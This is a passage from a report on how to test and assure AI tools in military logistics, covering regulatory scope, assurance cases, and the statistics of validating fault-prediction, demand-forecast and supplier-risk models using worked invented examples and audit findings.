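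The Act does not define where a defence purpose ends, so it is unclear whether some back-office uses are exempt. A defence ministry that uses AI to sort applications from civilian accountants can't safely assume it is exempt, because the Act lists recruitment and promotion tools as high-risk. An exempt buyer can still benefit from asking for the test documents that the supplier has to prepare for civilian customers.

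The table shows how the rules might apply to three common systems.

| System | Ministry of Defence directive | US Department of Defense manual | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts forecast | In scope, as logistics planning | Covered if it uses supervised learning and comes through formal acquisition | Exempt if used only for defence |
| Promotion screen | In scope, as a personnel application | Covered on the same conditions | Probably exempt for soldiers, uncertain for civilian staff |
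| Report-drafting tool | Depends on the risk of the document, if it is an ordinary office tool | Not covered, because it is generative AI | A general commercial product is in scope for its supplier |

### Building an assurance case

Following the rules can produce many test results without settling whether a system is good enough. An assurance case connects the results to that decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. The framework's main claim for any system is that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve what it is meant to, without unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in service. The framework is a proposal from officials in the Pentagon's AI office and outside researchers, not binding policy.

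A team divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. For an invented parts forecast, the claims might be as follows:

- The forecast predicts monthly demand at least as well as the planners did. The evidence is a comparison on a year of orders that the developers have not seen.
- The stock figures it relies on are accurate. The evidence is a shelf count of 300 randomly chosen parts.
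- It marks any part for which it has too little history. The evidence is a trial with new part numbers.
- Someone will notice if it fails to recommend an order. The evidence is a trial in which testers remove recommendations from the planners' list.

The fuel-pump demand forecast in the first section would have passed the first check, but the second and fourth could have exposed the problem. Writing the claims down makes it harder to overlook one without evidence.

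Kapusta and colleagues warn that separate reviews can each approve a system and miss a weakness that lies between them. In their example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, but neither considers that manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. The same could happen in a supply office, where developers test the model, data managers check that every field has an entry, and nobody counts the stock on the shelves. Kapusta and colleagues also observe that much of the literature on risk addresses only direct physical injury, so a back-office team can't use an existing safety checklist unchanged.

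Powell and Oswald (2024), writing about AI in UK national security, caution that an assurance case can become a "rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer does not scrutinise it properly. Suppliers have an incentive to select favourable evidence, so the approver should ask of each claim what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. For example, "No user has complained" is weak evidence when users would be unlikely to notice the error.

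### Rating three systems

All details and figures in this example and the next are invented. The ratings illustrate the reasoning and are not predictions of what the Ministry of Defence would decide.

The parts forecast recommends orders for 4,000 types of part. Most are cheap and arrive within two weeks, so a bad forecast causes a short delay that storekeepers soon notice, and this use of the forecast is rated minor. Sixty types take more than six months to arrive, and an aircraft can't fly without them. Errors are also more likely for these sixty, because squadrons order them so rarely that the model has little history to learn from. Forecasting them is therefore rated major. Treating the forecast as two separate uses lets the team count the stock on the shelf for all sixty types and spend much less effort on the rest.

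The promotion screen ranks 3,000 personnel files and passes the top 2,000 to a selection board. A wrongly rejected officer probably won't know what went wrong, and the board never sees the file. Later records won't show the mistake either, because nobody can observe how the officer would have performed in the higher rank. Statisticians call data with such gaps censored. The harm to a career may also be hard to reverse, so the rating is major. Before approval, the board should read a random sample of rejected files mixed in with the others, without knowing which were rejected. If the board read all 3,000 files and used the ranking only to set their order, the rating might fall to moderate, although the order could still influence the readers.

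The drafting tool turns a unit's notes into its weekly vehicle report, and the officer who wrote the notes checks the draft. A wrong word affects one unit's figures for one week, so this use is minor when considered by itself.

### When many users share one small error

Now suppose that 2,000 units each use the drafting tool to write one report a week. In one report out of 200, the tool drops a qualification, so that "three trucks available for training only" becomes "three trucks available". Each unit would see the error about once in four years, too seldom for any officer to recognise a pattern. Across the army, though, it would happen in about ten reports a week (2,000 ÷ 200), or 520 a year. When headquarters added up the reports, it would count about 30 vehicles too many every week.

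The clerks who used to write the reports also got one in 200 wrong by three vehicles, but they overstated the number as often as they understated it. Their errors largely cancelled out, and the weekly total was usually within about ten vehicles of the truth. The tool's errors all go in the same direction, so its total is much less accurate. A comparison of error rates would not show this difference, because the tool makes as many mistakes as the clerks did.

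A small test could easily miss this error. If testers check 200 drafts, the chance that none of them contains it is 37% (0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times). For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need to check about 600. Testers should therefore base the size of the test on how many reports the whole army will produce, which matters far more here than the harm from any single report.

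Running the same model a second time with different instructions may not help either. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same answer, which differed from the human label, on 191 questions, about one in six. The experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and the human coders may have been wrong in some of those cases. Even so, agreement between setups of one model is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the setups can share a mistake.

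The approval process can hide the problem too. JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that cascade from one system to another, but Part 1 contains no method for adding up the risk of many small uses. If ten commands each rate their own use of the drafting tool as minor, each can approve it locally, and nobody responsible for the army's total has to look at it. A shared tool therefore needs a second rating that covers all its uses together and involves the people who rely on the combined figures.

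That second rating depends on which vehicles the errors affect. If the army has 9,000 vehicles of many types, counting 30 too many is an error of 0.3%, which planners could probably tolerate. But units are most likely to write "for training only" about old or scarce equipment. If most of the 30 are bridge-laying vehicles, and the army has only 90 of those, the error could leave a brigade without a way across a river.

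## Testing a model that predicts equipment faults

A prediction that a gearbox will fail next month is harder to check than a vehicle report, which an officer can compare with the vehicles on the day it arrives. If mechanics respond to the prediction by removing the gearbox, nobody will see whether it would have failed. Anyone testing a fault predictor therefore has to plan in advance how to find out whether its predictions are right.

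### From sensor readings to a warning

Maintainers can replace a part after it breaks, at fixed intervals, or when there is evidence that it will soon fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) illustrates the difference with a tyre. On a fixed schedule, mechanics might replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive system combines sensor readings with the history of similar tyres to estimate when this one will need replacing.

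To build such a system, engineers collect readings such as temperature, vibration and pressure, and match them with repair records. The model learns which readings tended to come before a failure and gives each part in service a score, such as its chance of failing within a month. When the score passes a threshold the engineers have chosen, the software sends a warning, and a maintainer inspects or replaces the part. Some models don't use sensor data. By January 2022 the US Air Force was tracking 16 types of aircraft with a set of tools that included one model based on flight, maintenance and supply records and another based on sensor data, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022).

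The repair history is often the less reliable half of the data. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes "swaptronics", in which airmen who can't find the cause of a fault replace the most likely part, then the next most likely. In one case they replaced every part in a system. If developers treat each replacement as a failure, the model learns to predict which parts mechanics will replace rather than which will fail. Recorded flight hours can also be wrong. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their hours to meet training requirements, which makes parts look older than they are.

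### Two reviews in 2022

The Pentagon's inspector general planned to audit whether predictive maintenance was meeting its goals for cost and availability. During planning, the team found that none of the services had fully adopted it. They defined full adoption as maintainers regularly replacing parts because of forecasts, outside any trial, and no weapon system met that definition in June 2022. The team therefore examined how far the services had followed the department's policy instead.

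GAO published its own review that December. Its auditors studied documents, interviewed officials and visited units that included an Army infantry division and an Air Force refuelling wing. They left out the F-35, which GAO covers separately. The Defense Department first told the services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002, but 20 years later they were still using it mainly in trials and on selected parts. Neither review measured how often any model's predictions were right.

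GAO also found that the services generally had no specific way to measure results. Officials relied on their own judgement and on existing statistics, such as repair times and the share of aircraft fit to fly, which depend on many factors besides the model. Only the Navy had developed specific measures, and it too lacked a repeatable plan for evaluation.

By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, and each had put an organisation in charge of predictive maintenance. But six of the eight recommendations on measuring and monitoring results were still open, all of them for the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps. The Navy had completed its two and now tracks figures such as unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour. The Army expected it might develop its measures in 2027.

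Meanwhile, the services are buying more of these tools. Simkins (2026), in *US Navy, Gecko Robotics surge AI maintenance contract to $300M*, reported that the Navy expanded a maintenance contract with Gecko Robotics to $300 million in October 2026. The company uses drones, wall-climbing robots and fixed sensors to gather data on hulls, decks and welds. The same month, Singsit (2026), in *StandardAero wins USAF predictive maintenance deal for F100-220 engines*, reported an Air Force award for predictive tools on a jet engine.

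*Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an AI tool that soldiers use to look up repair instructions, search for parts and write up faults for a supervisor to vet. The tool doesn't predict faults, and a tester can compare its answers with the manual the same day, so it doesn't need the methods described here.

### What the services say they have saved

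The services gave GAO's auditors many examples of success. Most are "cost avoidances", meaning estimates of money the service would otherwise have spent.

| Equipment | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 helicopters | $215 million avoided and 5,324 maintenance hours freed over six years | Army estimate |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million avoided over five years | Navy estimate of the effect of changing maintenance intervals |
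| Navy F/A-18 and related jets | About 80% fewer in-flight episodes of oxygen or pressure trouble, and $110 million avoided | Comparison with earlier years, and a Navy estimate |
| Marine Corps amphibious vehicles | 32% less downtime after 18 months | Marine Corps report on an early trial |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft | $1.2 million avoided and 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance eliminated in under two years | Officials' estimate |

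The UH-60 saving is about $40,000 per hour freed, so most of it can't be labour. The rest presumably comes from parts the Army didn't buy and damage it believes it prevented. The saving from prevented damage depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Army officials told GAO that they were confident of the benefits but lacked the measures and historical data to show cause and effect.

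Some claims have better support than others. Maintainers removed H-1 bearings that turned out to be cracked or contaminated, so those warnings reflected physical damage, but the 29 emergency landings that the Navy says it avoided are still an estimate. In another case, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a malfunction in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. An Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. That may well be true, but testing it would have meant leaving the gearbox in place, which would have been indefensible.

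The number of episodes among the jets rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017, and the Navy introduced its tool in 2019. A service that acts after a steep rise may see some improvement even if its action has no effect. To isolate the tool's effect, analysts would need to compare these jets with similar jets that lacked the tool over the same period.

The largest recent claim is Roza's report that a fault-data system developed by airmen has already saved $180 million in maintenance costs for the C-130J transport aircraft. Such a saving doesn't necessarily mean that more aircraft can fly. In *Military Readiness*, a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, Maurer (2026) reports that the C-130J met its availability goal in only one of the ten fiscal years to 2024, partly because of shortages of maintenance staff.

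A poorly chosen measure can also hide whether prediction is working. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) reports that delays at the Air Force's repair depots have grown considerably since fiscal year 2019. But the Air Force judges its depots against a target date that it revises when a depot finds unplanned work. Officials told GAO they didn't want to penalise depots for problems outside their control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*. That is fair to the depots, but fault prediction is supposed to reduce unplanned work, and a target date revised to allow for that work can't show whether it has.

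### Warnings for 500 parts

The figures in this example and its later variations are invented. An air force has 500 hydraulic pumps in service, and 2% of them, or ten, fail each month. A model predicts 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pumps.

| | Model as tested | After the sensor change |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 8 | 5 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms (5% of 490) | 24.5 | 24.5 |
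| Total warnings | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| Share of warnings that are true | 25% | 17% |

The figures are monthly averages, so some include half a pump. Precision, the share of warnings that are true, is only about 25% here because the base rate is low, with 49 sound pumps for every failing one. Overall accuracy does not help a tester, since a program that never gave a warning would score 98%, higher than the model's 94.7%.

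Suppose a contractor fits a new vibration sensor that gives slightly lower readings on worn pumps. The software still runs normally, but the model now catches only half the failures. Missed failures rise from two a month to five, but total warnings fall by only three a month, because most warnings were false alarms and those continue as before.

A manager who watches the number of warnings would probably not notice the problem. Even with the original sensor, the monthly total would vary by chance between about 22 and 43. A control chart, which separates real changes from ordinary variation, would need more than a year of monthly totals to detect a drop of three. The misses are a better signal because a failed pump is hard to overlook, but a single bad month proves little, because even with the original sensor, five or more misses would occur in about one month in 20.

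Some measures even improve as the model gets worse. In its trials, the Navy aimed to cut the share of F/A-18 maintenance that was reactive, or done after something broke, from 40% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. In the pump example, two of the 34.5 monthly replacements, or 6%, are reactive. If the false-alarm rate doubled, mechanics would replace 24.5 more sound pumps each month and the reactive share would fall to 3%, although the model would prevent no more failures. The Navy now also tracks unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour, a measure that is less likely to improve when the model gets worse.

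### How many failures a test needs

The strength of a test depends mainly on how many failures it includes. A month-long test of all 500 pumps would include only about ten failures. A model that catches half of all failures on average would catch eight or more in about one in 18 such tests, and one that catches 80% would catch six or fewer in about one in eight. With 100 failures, which would take ten months to collect, testers could tell the two models apart, because the better one would nearly always catch between 72 and 88 and the worse one between 40 and 60.

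Testers also have to decide beforehand what counts as predicting a failure. If a replacement pump takes three weeks to arrive, a warning two days before the failure may prevent an emergency in flight but won't keep the aircraft available. It makes sense to report both the share of failures with any warning and the share with enough warning to get the part. Without a limit on the time between warning and failure, a pump that fails a year after the warning could count as a correct prediction.

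### Parts that never get the chance to fail

Suppose the mechanics in the pump example remove every pump that gets a warning. Each month they take out 32 or 33 pumps, all still working. About eight would have failed within the month, but the records don't show which. The data are censored, as with the promotion screen.

A manager could easily count every removal in those records as a prevented failure and conclude that the model prevented about 32 failures a month, four times the true number. A sceptical mechanic who sees working pumps come off the aircraft might conclude that every warning was false. The records cannot show that either of them is wrong.

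Retraining can make the problem worse. If developers label the removed pumps as failures, the new model learns to repeat the old one's warnings, including the false alarms. If they label the pumps as sound, the model learns to treat signs of a coming failure as harmless. A more accurate label would record only that each pump lasted at least until its removal. The usual statistical methods for such data assume that a pump's removal was unrelated to its chance of failing. That assumption is false here, because mechanics acted on the warnings and removed pumps that looked likely to fail.

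In 2022 the US services couldn't reliably identify parts that maintainers had removed because of a forecast and that hadn't yet failed. The DoD Inspector General found no common supply code for them. Depots normally issue a replacement only in exchange for a broken part, so Air Force and Navy officials had to arrange exceptions for their trials. The department planned to introduce a code and a new tag by December 2022. The code would show why maintainers removed a part, but not whether the removal was justified.

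### Three ways to recover the missing outcomes

Technicians can inspect the removed parts. This adds no danger, because the parts are already off the aircraft, but it takes skilled labour. Taking apart only a random sample of the removed pumps would reduce the work. If the technicians judged that a quarter of the sample would soon have failed, that would imply about eight true warnings a month and, with the two known misses, a detection rate of eight in ten. After the sensor change, the same calculation would give five in ten, so regular inspections would have exposed the fault. The technicians shouldn't know which pumps had warnings, and their sample should include some pumps that were removed for other reasons, since people tend to find the damage they expect. Even a careful inspection shows only wear, not when the pump would have failed, and some electronic parts fail without visible damage.

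Another method is to record the model's warnings without showing them to maintainers, who carry on as before, and later compare the warnings with what broke. This gives the clearest evidence, but in the example it means accepting eight failures a month that a warning might have prevented. That may be acceptable for a cabin light but not for a helicopter gearbox, where an independent engineer should at least see each warning and be able to order an inspection. Existing replacement schedules can also spoil the test, because maintainers who replace pumps at a fixed age remove some before anyone can see whether they would have failed.

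The US Navy came close to running such a test by accident. During the first shipboard demonstration, the crew of the destroyer USS Mason didn't act on the model's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The later condition of any part the crew left in place could have shown whether the prompt was correct.

The cheapest method uses old records from before the warnings began to influence removals. Developers train the model on earlier years, and testers try it on later years and on bases that were not in the training data. If testers instead divide the readings at random, readings from the same pump end up in both the training and the test data, and the model appears more accurate than it is. Testing on later years can reveal drift, and testing on other bases can show whether the model works in a different climate. But the old records may share the training data's errors,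 including those from swaptronics.

| Method | Cost | Safety | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect removed parts | Moderate to high, lower with a random sample | No added risk | Shows wear, not the date of failure |
| Run the model without acting on it | Low for the software, but the failures can be expensive | Unsuitable where a failure could kill | Existing schedules may hide outcomes |
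| Test on later periods and other bases | Low if the records exist | No added risk | Repeats errors in the old records |

It is sensible to start with the old records, since there is little reason to run a more expensive test on a model that fails on them. Testers can then run the model without showing its warnings to maintainers, on parts whose failure is only a nuisance. For parts whose failure is dangerous, inspection is usually the only acceptable way to find out whether a warning was right, and it has to continue for as long as maintainers act on the warnings.

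### Why maintainers stop responding

For the 500 pumps, three in four warnings are false, so about one in four mechanics would find no fault behind any of the first five warnings they investigated. Such a mechanic could reasonably put the sixth at the bottom of the list, especially on a busy day. If mechanics came to ignore half of all warnings, a model that detects 80% of failures would prevent at most 40% of them, and a test of the software alone would not reveal this loss.

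Officials from all four services told GAO that maintainers were sometimes reluctant to act on predictions, partly because they doubted them. Overworked staff also hesitated to work on something that wasn't broken. On USS Mason, the crew responded more often in a second demonstration, after engineers had corrected the algorithms and coached the sailors. Because both changes came together, it isn't clear which mattered more. The higher response rate also doesn't show that the predictions were right.

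*AI-Based Predictive Maintenance to Enhance Readiness, Reduce In-Flight Failures*, a blog post by the vendor C3 AI, describes a military aircrew that kept flying through a series of warnings because its squadron had had a run of faulty pressure sensors. The crew landed safely and its reasoning was sound, but the same reasoning would have led it to keep flying if the fault had been real.

False alarms appear in workshop records because technicians test the part and record "No Fault Found". Lockheed Martin's *Analytics Services* (2023) advertises software for the C-130J that is meant to reduce such cases by suggesting which fault codes maintainers should investigate and which they can monitor on later flights. This may help, but any code marked for monitoring could be a missed fault, so a buyer should ask how many of the monitored faults later became serious.

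Engineers can also raise the threshold for a warning. Suppose a stricter setting for the pumps catches 60% of failures and gives false alarms on 1% of sound pumps. Mechanics would then get about 11 warnings a month instead of 32 or 33, and more than half would be correct, but the model would miss four failures a month instead of two. If mechanics had been ignoring half the warnings under the old setting but acted on every warning under the stricter one, they would prevent six failures a month instead of four.

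### When a fixed schedule is better

Testers have to compare a model with the alternatives, including waiting for parts to break. At the original setting, mechanics replace 32.5 pumps to prevent eight failures, or about four per failure. If a failure costs less than about four replacements, letting the pumps fail is cheaper. After the sensor change, the model is worth using only if a failure costs at least about six replacements.

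A fixed schedule works well for parts that wear out at a predictable age. If nearly all seals of one type last at least 900 hours and few reach 1,200 (again invented figures), replacing them at 800 prevents most failures without any sensors. A fixed schedule also suits cheap parts, parts that give no measurable sign before they fail, and parts that fail too rarely to test a model. At one failure a year across the fleet, collecting 100 failures would take 100 years.

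Replacing parts on a schedule does little good if a part is equally likely to fail at any age, because a new part is no safer than the old one. Schedules also need correct records of hours, which ALIS often lacked. When pilots round their hours up, maintainers replace parts too early, which wastes money but is safer than replacing them too late.

The supply of spare parts can also determine whether predictive maintenance is practical. The Air Force chose certain parts of its KC-135 tanker aircraft for predictive maintenance because it had plenty of spares, but three years later it had none left. The Navy argued that predictive maintenance does not suit all weapon systems, and GAO agreed in a reply quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?*.

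For safety-critical parts, maintainers can keep the fixed limit and use the model only to call for earlier replacement. If the model misses a failing part, the crew is no worse off than under the fixed limit alone, as long as nobody skips an inspection because the screen shows no warning. Using a model to extend the limit is riskier and needs stronger evidence. In 2018 an Army unit in Hawaii used predictive methods to adjust the timing of jobs such as oil changes on its trucks and saved 6,100 hours of work in a year. The savings appeared in the records immediately, but if some of the new intervals were too long, the extra engine wear could take years to show.

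## Testing demand forecasts and supplier checks

Errors in a demand forecast are slow to show because a depot usually has enough stock to hide them for months. A mistake about a supplier can stay hidden even longer, until a mechanic fits a bad part.

### How a forecast sets the reorder point

Stock software typically recommends a purchase when stock falls to the reorder point. This equals the expected demand during the delivery time plus safety stock, an extra amount held in case units ask for more than expected.

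In this invented example, units request an average of 100 valves a month and the supplier takes six months to deliver, so the expected demand during delivery is 600. Monthly requests have a standard deviation of 20. If each month varies independently, the standard deviation of a six-month total is about 49 (20 × √6). Planners who accept running short on about one order in 40 hold twice that, or 98 valves, as safety stock. The reorder point is therefore 698. *Inventory Systems*, a university text, describes this kind of minimum service level as an alternative to putting a price on unmet demand.

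Now suppose the software forecasts 80 requests a month when the actual number is 100. The reorder point drops to 578, which lasts almost six months, so storekeepers fill every request until the last week before the delivery. The delivery is too small because the software sized it for 80 requests a month. When somebody sees an empty shelf, the error is about six months old, and a corrective order takes another six months to arrive.

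Such delays are normal for the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the consumable items that US forces use. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports that 70% of the items the agency stocks take suppliers more than six months to deliver.

### A shortage that looks like a perfect forecast

A temporary shortage can cause forecasting software to underestimate demand. Units request 100 valves a month, but a supply interruption limits the depot to issuing 80. The software records what the depot issues, not what units request, so it forecasts and orders 80 a month, and the depot continues to issue 80. The measured forecast error is zero, while requests for 20 valves a month, or 240 a year, go unmet.

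The shortage can also continue after the supplier recovers, because the software keeps ordering 80 valves a month. The depot then can't issue more than 80, so the next month's record matches the forecast. These records are censored because they don't show demand above 80, just as records of pumps that mechanics remove early don't show when the pumps would have failed.

| Monthly figure | If the depot records only issues | If it also records requests |
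|---|---|---|
| Recorded demand | 80 | 100 |
| Forecast | 80 | 80 at first, then 100 after correction |
| Measured error of the first forecast | 0 | 20 |
| Share of requests filled during the shortage | Unknown | 80% |

To fix the system, the depot has to record every request, including those it can't fill, and base the forecast on requests. It should also track the share of requests it fills. Where old records show only the items issued, developers can mark the months when stock ran out and treat demand in those months as at least the number issued.

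Request records can also misstate demand. Suppose units need 100 valves a month but receive only 80. If they resubmit their unmet requests every month, the record shows 100 requests, then 120, then 140, although the need hasn't changed. The software must link each repeat to the original request. Units may also stop asking for valves they know are unavailable. Recorded requests then fall to 80 and the share filled rises to 100%, although the shortage is as bad as before. Workshop records can reveal the shortage by showing vehicles waiting for valves and mechanics taking valves from other vehicles.

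Testers can check the repaired forecast with a part that has never run out. In a copy of the part's records, they cap the quantity issued at 80% of the true figure for a year, mark the shortage and run the forecast. Since they know the real demand, they can see whether the model recovers it.

The Defense Logistics Agency avoids part of the problem by scoring the forecasts it receives from the services against orders, not issues. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) gives the formula:

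accuracy = 1 − (difference between forecast and orders ÷ the larger of the two)

A forecast of four parts scores 25% if one is ordered. The valve forecast would score 80% against the number requested but 100% against the number issued. At the time of the audit, the agency compared three months of forecasts with orders from a three-month period that ended two months later. For a part that takes six months to arrive, testers should instead score the forecast that was in force when planners had to place the order.

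### A forecast multiplied by nine

The Army's forecasts averaged 20% accuracy in fiscal year 2021, by the agency's measure. The DoD Inspector General found that the Army had overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others it hadn't forecast. The Army accepted the recommendations but disputed the findings, saying the auditors had not allowed enough for changes in requirements outside the forecasting process.

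Anniston Army Depot forecast a need for 415 shock absorber housings for Abrams tanks but ordered 232. When auditors asked why, staff found that the cause was an error in a parts list, not a change in requirements. The error had made the planning software multiply the forecast by nine, and staff believed it dated from March 2019. The forecast did not look absurd because it was less than double the actual orders. The same error affected 32 other items and overstated the forecasts by $7.4 million in all. The Defense Logistics Agency bought $517,831 too much of one item, but it doesn't rely only on the services' forecasts, which limited the damage.

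The agency's software had flagged the housing forecast in nine months of that year. Depot staff checked it only against the planning software that had produced it, and the agency accepted their answer in seven of those months. The Army also circulated monthly accuracy figures, but some staff told auditors that they didn't know what counted as a good or bad figure. A better check would have compared the parts list with the number of housings mechanics had used on recent tanks.

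Like ALIS, Anniston's software was conventional, but an AI forecast using the same parts list would have the same error. The auditors examined only four forecasts in detail and chose them for their large differences, so the case does not show how common such errors are.

### Parts that almost nobody orders

About 80% of the Defense Logistics Agency's five million items average zero demand a year, according to Bella. A Department of Defense supply manual (2018) classifies a part as "non-forecastable" if past demand is too infrequent for any quantitative model. AI can't find a pattern in a history with almost no orders, although it may be able to learn something from similar parts.

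Suppose, with invented figures, that a depot manages 1,000 types of part and units request each type once every five years on average. In any year, about 82% of the types get no request, so a program that always forecasts zero would look accurate but leave the depot with no stock to fill about 200 requests. The agency's accuracy formula is undefined when the forecast and the orders are both zero, because it divides zero by zero. Testers need to know how an average accuracy score handles these parts before they rely on it.

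Testers can't tell whether the forecast for one such part is right, because 37% of these types would go five years without a request by chance alone. They can judge the forecast for the whole group, which should usually produce between about 170 and 230 requests a year. If the model predicts 120, its forecast is too low, though testers can't tell for which parts. They can also replay past years to work out what the model would have bought, how much that would have cost, and how many requests would have gone unfilled. They should compare these results with those of a simple rule, such as keeping one of every part that an aircraft can't fly without.

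A model trained only on orders may also recommend disposing of parts that the service will need. In September 2023 the US Navy had 81,829 types of item that nobody had ordered for at least five years, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). These 2.5 million pieces were worth $2.1 billion and cost $9 million to store in fiscal year 2024. Some are probably waste, but the lack of orders doesn't show which ones. If the Navy disposes of a part it needs, having it made again can take a year or more. An engineer who knows the equipment should therefore review each disposal of a critical part.

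### When peacetime orders stop being a guide

War changes the demand for many parts at once. In another invented example, a squadron uses ten fuel filters a month in peacetime and 30 in wartime. The reorder point is 75, enough for seven and a half months of peacetime flying but only two and a half months of war. If the software forecasts demand by averaging the past 12 months, then after three months of war it predicts 15 filters a month, half the real need. Retraining would eventually correct the forecast, but the supplier needs six months to deliver.

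One test is to train the model on records from before a past deployment or large exercise and see whether the purchases it recommends would have met demand. Suitable records may be scarce. A former defence logistician writing in Inbound Logistics' *Enabling Smarter Government Logistics* says the US military lost much of its demand data from before September 2001 when it changed computer systems, though the article gives no figures. Demand in an old campaign may also not resemble demand in the next one.

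Testers can also triple the flying hours, double delivery times or remove a supplier in a simulation. If the model's only input is past orders, tripling the planned flying hours won't change its forecast, so planners will know they need a separate wartime estimate. A model that uses flying hours may only triple its forecast, which could still be too low if dust or battle damage wears out filters faster. The most useful result is how many days pass before the squadron runs out of filters.

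The Department of Defense manual tells planners to determine separate stock levels for peacetime, wartime and periods of intense operations, so a good peacetime forecast is evidence only for the peacetime level.

### What the Defense Logistics Agency has measured

*AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025) reports that the agency had more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use in March 2025. Its AI officer, Ruksana Lodi, said AI can prevent both shortages and overstocking, but the published numbers support a more modest claim.

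Bella, writing for the agency, reports that its published forecast is 47% accurate and biased upward by 15%, while simply repeating past demand is 50% accurate. The published forecast comes mainly from older statistical methods, so these figures are not evidence against machine learning. But they show that a new model should have to beat repeating past demand as well as the forecast it replaces.

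| Use | Reported result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts using the Army's own consumption data for Bradley vehicle parts | 8% better accuracy for fast-moving items, but no gain for almost 80% of items | Simulation |
| Machine-learning forecast for 50,000 items | $102 million less over-forecasting and 3.5% better accuracy | Simulation |
| Prediction of suppliers' delivery times | Error reduced by 32 days and buyers' workload by 5% | Estimate |
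| Supplier risk | More than 19,000 of 43,000 suppliers marked as potentially high risk | Count of warnings, with no error rate |
| Counterfeit parts | A tool identifies suppliers that might sell them | Description, with no count of counterfeits found |

The agency began using the Bradley results for some items in July 2025 and planned to monitor them. That month it also restarted the machine-learning forecast, which it had first tried in 2019. Simulations are a sensible start, but a simulation that uses records of supplies issued could favor a model that reproduces old shortages.

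In March 2025 the agency used the delivery-time model to change 165,000 delivery times, which feed directly into reorder points. In the valve example, a delivery time that is 32 days too short lowers the reorder point by about 105 valves, more than the whole safety stock. Testers should check whether the training data include overdue orders that have not yet arrived. If the data cover only completed deliveries, the model will tend to predict times that are too short.

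Managers did not accept every change the model recommended. If the agency keeps both the model's figure and the one managers preferred, it can compare them with actual delivery dates and learn which was more accurate.

Other plans are harder to judge. The agency aimed to reach 85% "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, but *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (Swank, 2026) does not define the measure, so the target can't be reliably compared with the 47%. An AI tool to predict late suppliers was still being planned in February 2026, according to *The Digital Quartermaster* (Hayes, 2026).

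Adarryl Roberts, the Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer, told a conference that month not to wait for perfect data, because people already make decisions with imperfect data, the agency reported. That is reasonable if staff measure how imperfect the data are before they let the software place large orders.

### Suppliers wrongly flagged or cleared

The agency's supplier models look for companies that may sell counterfeit, substandard or overpriced items. Roberts (2025) reports in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* that, of 43,000 suppliers analysed, more than 19,000 (about 44%) were marked as potentially high risk. Roberts also describes an investigation that began with information from the models and ended in a guilty plea. The supplier had falsely certified that parts made in Turkey came from the United States. The case shows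 that the models can produce a useful lead, but not how many of their other warnings were right.

As with the pumps, a low base rate would make most warnings false. Suppose 2% of the 43,000 suppliers were really selling bad parts. Even if the models caught all 860 of them, fewer than one warning in 20 would be correct. Another agency official, quoted by ExecutiveGov, said that a risk tool had identified at least 350 high-risk suppliers while screening about a million bids a day. The counts of 350 and 19,000 probably use different definitions of high risk, so a buyer has to ask what a warning means before rejecting a bid.

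The Pentagon also has a Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). According to SPRS's *Supplier Risk*, the system combines ten risk factors from three years of data, then ranks suppliers against one another and assigns each supplier one of five colours. A company's colour could therefore worsen because its competitors improved. The SPRS risk report also does not include whether a company is on the Defense Logistics Agency's list of qualified manufacturers, so a different risk report may give another result for the same company.

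When a buyer rejects an honest supplier because of a false warning, the supplier loses work and the military may pay more or wait longer. The agency never finds out how the rejected supplier would have performed, so often only the supplier can notice the error, and only if someone tells it about the warning. Many such errors could drive good companies out of a shrinking market. Bella reports that the number of small businesses in the US defence industry fell by 40% in a decade. If the rejected supplier is the only maker of a part, buyers will notice the error sooner because they have nobody else to buy from.

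A wrongly cleared supplier's parts can cause physical harm. They arrive with the right labels, storekeepers put them with good ones, and the first person to notice a fault may be a mechanic or a pilot. Finding one faulty part doesn't prevent further harm if the military can't trace the rest of the batch. POGO's *Pentagon Must Improve Oversight of Defective Spare Parts* describes an earlier inspector general's report, which found that the agency had failed to ensure defective parts were removed from supply. The Pentagon had also passed up more than $12 million in refunds.

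To measure how often a model flags good suppliers and clears bad ones, inspectors need to examine parts from random samples of both groups without knowing which are which. Past fraud cases are a weaker test because they mostly involve companies that investigators already suspected, and a model can score well by reproducing those suspicions. The sample of cleared suppliers has to be large. If inspectors check 300 and find no bad ones, up to about 1% could still be bad, or some 240 of the 24,000 suppliers that the agency's models did not flag. It makes sense to check more of the suppliers whose parts could bring down an aircraft.

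Buyers should also tell a rejected supplier the reason and let it respond. Successful challenges would reveal some false alarms, but not those affecting companies that didn't challenge their rejection.

### RAND's proposals for catching bad data

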